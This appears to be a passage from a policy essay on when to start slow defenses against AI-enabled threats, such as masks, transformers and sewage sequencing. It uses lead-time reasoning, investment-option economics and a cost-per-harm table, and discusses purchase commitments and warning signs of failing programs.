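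Under this rule, a planner would order the transformer now and put off the code review. But the rule is based only on the finishing date. A team that starts the review today fixes some flaws in the first week, and each fix can protect people long before the review ends, while a team that waits fixes nothing for nine months. A planner who cares about harm during the review or the wait should wait less than the formula suggests, or start on the most dangerous code and leave the rest for better tools.

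Waiting for better AI can save time only on the work that AI can shorten. If an order spends most of its time in a factory queue, waiting longer than the design work would take makes delivery later.

### Switching to a better method halfway

An early starter can often use the better method too. Suppose a defense takes three years to build, and after one year someone finds a way to halve whatever work remains. A builder who started at once does the remaining two years of work in one and finishes at year 2. A builder who waited for the discovery does all three years of work in a year and a half and finishes at year 2.5.

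The early builder loses time only if something prevents switching to the new method. If a contract fixes the old design, the project ends in year 3, half a year after the late starter's. The builder could still abandon the first project and start again alongside the late starter. This would waste money but no time, unless the first project has used up the budget, site or crew that the new method needs.

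Heller's spacecraft is an extreme case, because nobody can change its engine after launch. Aircraft engines can be replaced. The P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter, at first had poor range and performed badly at high altitude. After pilots complained, engineers fitted a different engine, the Merlin, according to the Modern War Institute essay. A planner can keep the same freedom with a contract that specifies the performance and the connections but leaves the internal design open for as long as possible.

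### Objections to starting early

*Designs go out of date.* In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory warn that advances in AI threaten the assumptions behind today's US defense architecture. They argue that weapons programs designed before capable machine intelligence cannot preserve national security by themselves. Their warning applies most to equipment built to beat one opponent's methods and least to basic equipment such as spare pumps.

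Someone who took the worry to its limit would never build anything. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) calls this limit the "incessant obsolescence postulate", which holds that whenever a probe leaves, a later one will arrive sooner with more modern equipment. The paper cautions that this is only a postulate and will eventually stop being true. For defenses, it also leaves out the protection an old mask gives its wearer while a better one is still being designed.

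The economists McDonald and Siegel make a more careful case for waiting in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, which studies projects that an investor can't undo and whose costs and benefits change unpredictably. Investing as soon as benefits exceed costs is a mistake, because the investor loses the chance to learn more first. Under reasonable assumptions, it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

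Long construction times complicate this advice in both directions. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* finds that simply adding up costs and benefits can lead to gross over-investment in such projects, but notes that builders can usually adjust their spending as they learn more. According to *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship*, uncertainty discourages investment when construction is quick but can encourage it when construction is slow enough, because an investor who waits may have nothing to sell when demand jumps. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that with long delays and plausible figures, uncertainty makes investors start slightly earlier and build smaller plants.

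These models describe profit-seeking firms, so they are loose guides for a government. Their conclusions still make sense for a mask stockpile, where a country unsure about the threat could order 10 million masks now and decide next year whether to order the other 20 million.

A related objection to buying now is that everything will be cheaper once AI runs the factories. Suppose a mask costs $25 today and will cost $10 in three years. Waiting saves $450 million on 30 million masks, but leaves workers without them for three more years. If the masks would avert $2 trillion of harm in a severe pandemic, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of such a pandemic is below about one in 13,000 a year. Masks also expire, but a planner can include the cost of replacing them every few years.

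A harder objection is that focusing on slow defenses will take money from fast ones that save more per dollar. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organizations that invest little in computer security, often because they don't expect to be attacked. AI should help them defend themselves, but old code, organizational inertia and reliance on people will limit the gain. The paper concludes that these organizations need investment now, before attacks become far more common. It suggests that governments fund tools that let outside companies quickly fix many customers' systems. Software defense therefore has slow steps too, and a planner who treats it as fast may start too late.

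### Threats that no defense covers

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) reject the strategy of racing to build defenses because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development.

The defenses do leave gaps. Vitalik Buterin's list of measures against airborne disease, for example, would do nothing for cattle. In 2001, Britain killed more than 6 million farm animals to control an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which cost the country over £8 billion. An attacker facing good masks and clean air might also choose a germ that spreads some other way.

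Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, argue the other side in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect restrictions on who can use powerful models to gain a few months at most, because open models are not far behind. So they think governments should spend on resilience, including help for schools, hospitals and power grids that can't test their own security. They say this rarely happens because resilience needs a legislature to find money and many agencies to work together, whereas a president can restrict an AI company alone.

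Their argument is strong against withholding individual models but weaker against an international halt on building new ones. A halt might gain years if it held, though nobody has shown that it would. Defenses are useful either way, because a halt would not remove the models that people have already downloaded. But a partial defense is a poor reason to take more risk elsewhere. If masks and clean air stopped nine attacks in ten, and the number of attempts rose tenfold, just as many attacks would succeed as before.

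### Why lead time alone is a poor ranking rule

Sorting defenses by lead time would put the slowest one first, even if it offered little protection. It would also mislead a team that has to do the work itself.

Suppose a utility has one engineering team and two jobs. Rebuilding a control room takes 12 months and prevents $1 million of expected harm a month once finished. Replacing exposed modems takes one month and prevents $500,000 a month. If the team starts with the control room, the utility can expect $12 million of harm before that job is done and $6.5 million in the 13 months before the modems are replaced, $18.5 million in total. If it starts with the modems, the total is $13.5 million.

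The operations researcher Wayne Smith proved in 1956 that a team that can do only one job at a time should divide each job's monthly value by its length and start with the highest result. This rule tends to put short jobs first.

The order changes if the slow job needs almost none of the team's time. Suppose the 12-month job is a transformer that takes an afternoon to order and then spends a year at the factory. The utility should place the order first and replace the modems while it waits, which brings the total down to $12.5 million. The advice to start slow defenses first therefore applies when the waiting can happen in the background, but not when the slow job occupies people the other defenses need.

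### Six defenses compared

The table shows how a planner at the end of 2026 might combine lead times, costs and benefits. It assumes that the two cyber defenses are needed now and the other four by January 2030. Figures marked † are invented. The others are estimates by RAND or by the biosecurity researcher Grimm, or are calculated from current lead times and prices. The cost of masks includes replacing them every five years.

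| Defense | Lead time | Share AI can shorten | Latest start date | Cost per year | Expected harm averted per year† | Harm averted per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying volunteers to patch open-source code | 6 months† | 50%† | Passed | $50 million† | $1 billion | $20 |
| 30 million reusable masks | 3 years | 5%† | January 2027 | $150 million | $2 billion | $13 |
| Manual operation of waterworks | 1 year† | 25%† | Passed | $100 million† | $1 billion | $10 |
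| Ten extra transformers | 3.5 years | 9% | Mid-2026 | $3 million† | $15 million | $5 |
| 10 million box-fan filters | 1 year | 5%† | January 2029 | $250 million† | $1 billion | $4 |
| Sewage sequencing | 3 years | 30%† | January 2027 | $130 million | $390 million | $3 |

None of the six defenses justifies waiting a year for better AI. Sewage sequencing comes closest, but AI could do only 30% of the three-year project, so it would save at most about 11 months even if it did that work instantly.

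Suppose the government has $310 million a year. If it buys in order of harm averted per dollar, it can afford the patching, masks, waterworks and transformers, which together avert about $4 billion of expected harm a year. If it buys the defenses with the longest lead times first, it can afford the transformers, masks and sequencing, which avert about $2.4 billion. The second list leaves out the fastest defense in the table, which also averts the most harm per dollar.

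The start dates still matter. The box-fan filters take only a year, so a planner with a fixed deadline of January 2030 could wait until 2029 to decide on them, accepting the chance that the threat arrives in 2028 or 2029. The transformers are already late, but a late spare still helps, and the queue may be longer next year.

The column of invented figures determines most of the ranking, so it deserves the most argument. The mask figure assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic in which masks would avert $2 trillion of harm. If the chance were ten times lower, masks would avert about $1.30 of harm per dollar spent, which is still a gain but less than the twofold margin that McDonald and Siegel's result suggests. The filters and the sequencing would avert less harm than they cost, while software patching and the waterworks would be unaffected. A planner can rerun the table with pessimistic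 and optimistic figures and start with the defenses that do well in both.

The rows also depend on one another. For example, most of the $390 million from sewage sequencing disappears if the government skips the masks. Filters and masks prevent some of the same infections, so adding their benefits together overstates the total. A better table would compare packages of defenses.

### Cheap steps that keep choices open

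A planner who can't yet justify a whole project can often start its slowest part for a small share of the total cost. Suppose a $1 billion defense takes three years, and the first year goes to permits and design, which cost $30 million. A government can fund only that year at first and still stay on schedule. If there is a 30% chance it will learn by then that the defense is pointless, having the option to stop saves an expected $291 million compared with committing the full $1 billion at the start.

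Three publications give this kind of advice. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* looks for "no regret" investments, which would benefit a society whether or not a new risk appears. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build the expertise and legal powers to regulate AI before deciding whether to use them, because institutions take a long time to create. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends continued support for research, skilled people and computing infrastructure regardless of beliefs about AI timelines. Policies on jobs can wait for measurable changes in employment and wages, but governments have to build the capacity to respond before then. None of the three is mainly about physical defenses, but the same reasoning applies to those defenses.

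For physical defenses, the cheap steps include:

- **Permits.** A city can get approval for a second well or a backup pump before it has the money to build. Permits can expire, so it should check how long they last.
- **Standard designs.** Utilities can agree on a few transformer models, and a regulator can approve a mask that several factories could make. AI labor helps most here.
- **Pilot lines and test sites.** A small production line shows whether a product works and trains the people who would run a large one. The Modern War Institute essay urges defense planners to expand laboratories and test ranges quickly.
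- **Reserved capacity.** The buyer pays a factory a yearly fee for the right to go first in an emergency.
- **Advance purchase commitments.** The buyer promises to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet, or that nobody makes in large enough amounts, once it meets an agreed standard.

The European Commission took the reserved-capacity approach in 2023, when it signed contracts with vaccine makers for up to 325 million doses a year in an emergency. The fee is at most €160 million a year, or about €0.50 per dose of capacity, which is far less than it costs to buy doses that may never match the germ. But a buyer can't tell from the contract whether a factory is ready, as the contamination at Emergent's Baltimore plant showed. The fee should therefore depend on the factory passing regular production tests.

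The best-documented purchase commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and kills many young children in poor countries. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion. To get a share, a company had to promise to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each, far below the price in rich countries. The fund temporarily added to that price to help pay for new factory capacity. Pfizer and GSK signed the first agreements in 2010.

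Ten years later, the economist Michael Kremer and two colleagues counted three vaccines and more than 150 million immunized children, and estimated that about 700,000 lives had been saved. Kremer was not a neutral judge, since he had long promoted such commitments. The first two vaccines were also nearly finished when the deal began, so the deal is better evidence that a commitment can expand production than that it can lead to an invention. Doctors Without Borders objected that the subsidy went to companies that already earned large profits from the vaccine.

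Defenses against AI-enabled attacks mostly need the kind of help this contract gave. Factories already know how to make reusable masks, transformers and far-UVC lamps, but hesitate to expand because orders may stop. Operation Warp Speed's promises to buy vaccine doses worked similarly. Buyers should commit to pay only for goods that pass a test they have published, and should specify what happens if a better design appears partway through the commitment.

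### Signs that a program is failing

A slow program can fail for years before anyone notices, because little is supposed to be finished yet. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, suggest measuring a country's readiness through indicators such as how many organizations install patches and how deep its stockpiles of medical countermeasures are. When they tried this for Australia, their main difficulty was that nobody had defined what a good score would be. Officials should therefore write down the target before they spend the money. After that, they should worry if:

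- **The finish date keeps moving.** If a project that was 36 months from completion is still 33 months away a year later, it is gaining three months a year. At that pace it will take another 11 years.
- **Progress reports count money spent or devices shipped.** A filter in a cupboard protects nobody. The report should say how many rooms passed a test or how many workers have a mask that fits.
- **Nobody has budgeted for replacements.** Several US states bought their masks in one rush in 2020 and then watched them expire together.
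- **Drills never happen, or never go wrong.** A drill in which everything works was probably too easy.
- **Alarms don't change what anyone does.** BioWatch, a US program that has sampled city air for dangerous germs since the early 2000s, ran more than 7 million tests and reported 149 detections, all from natural sources. No attack took place in that time, so the record can't show whether BioWatch would catch one. But officials who have seen only harmless alarms may hesitate over a real one.
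- **A new order would arrive sooner than the existing one.** Suppose a utility has waited one year of a three-year order, and another supplier offers delivery in 20 months. Cancelling and reordering would save four months. Planners should ask for fresh quotes every year, because a fall this steep would mean that the slow step is no longer as slow as the plan assumed.
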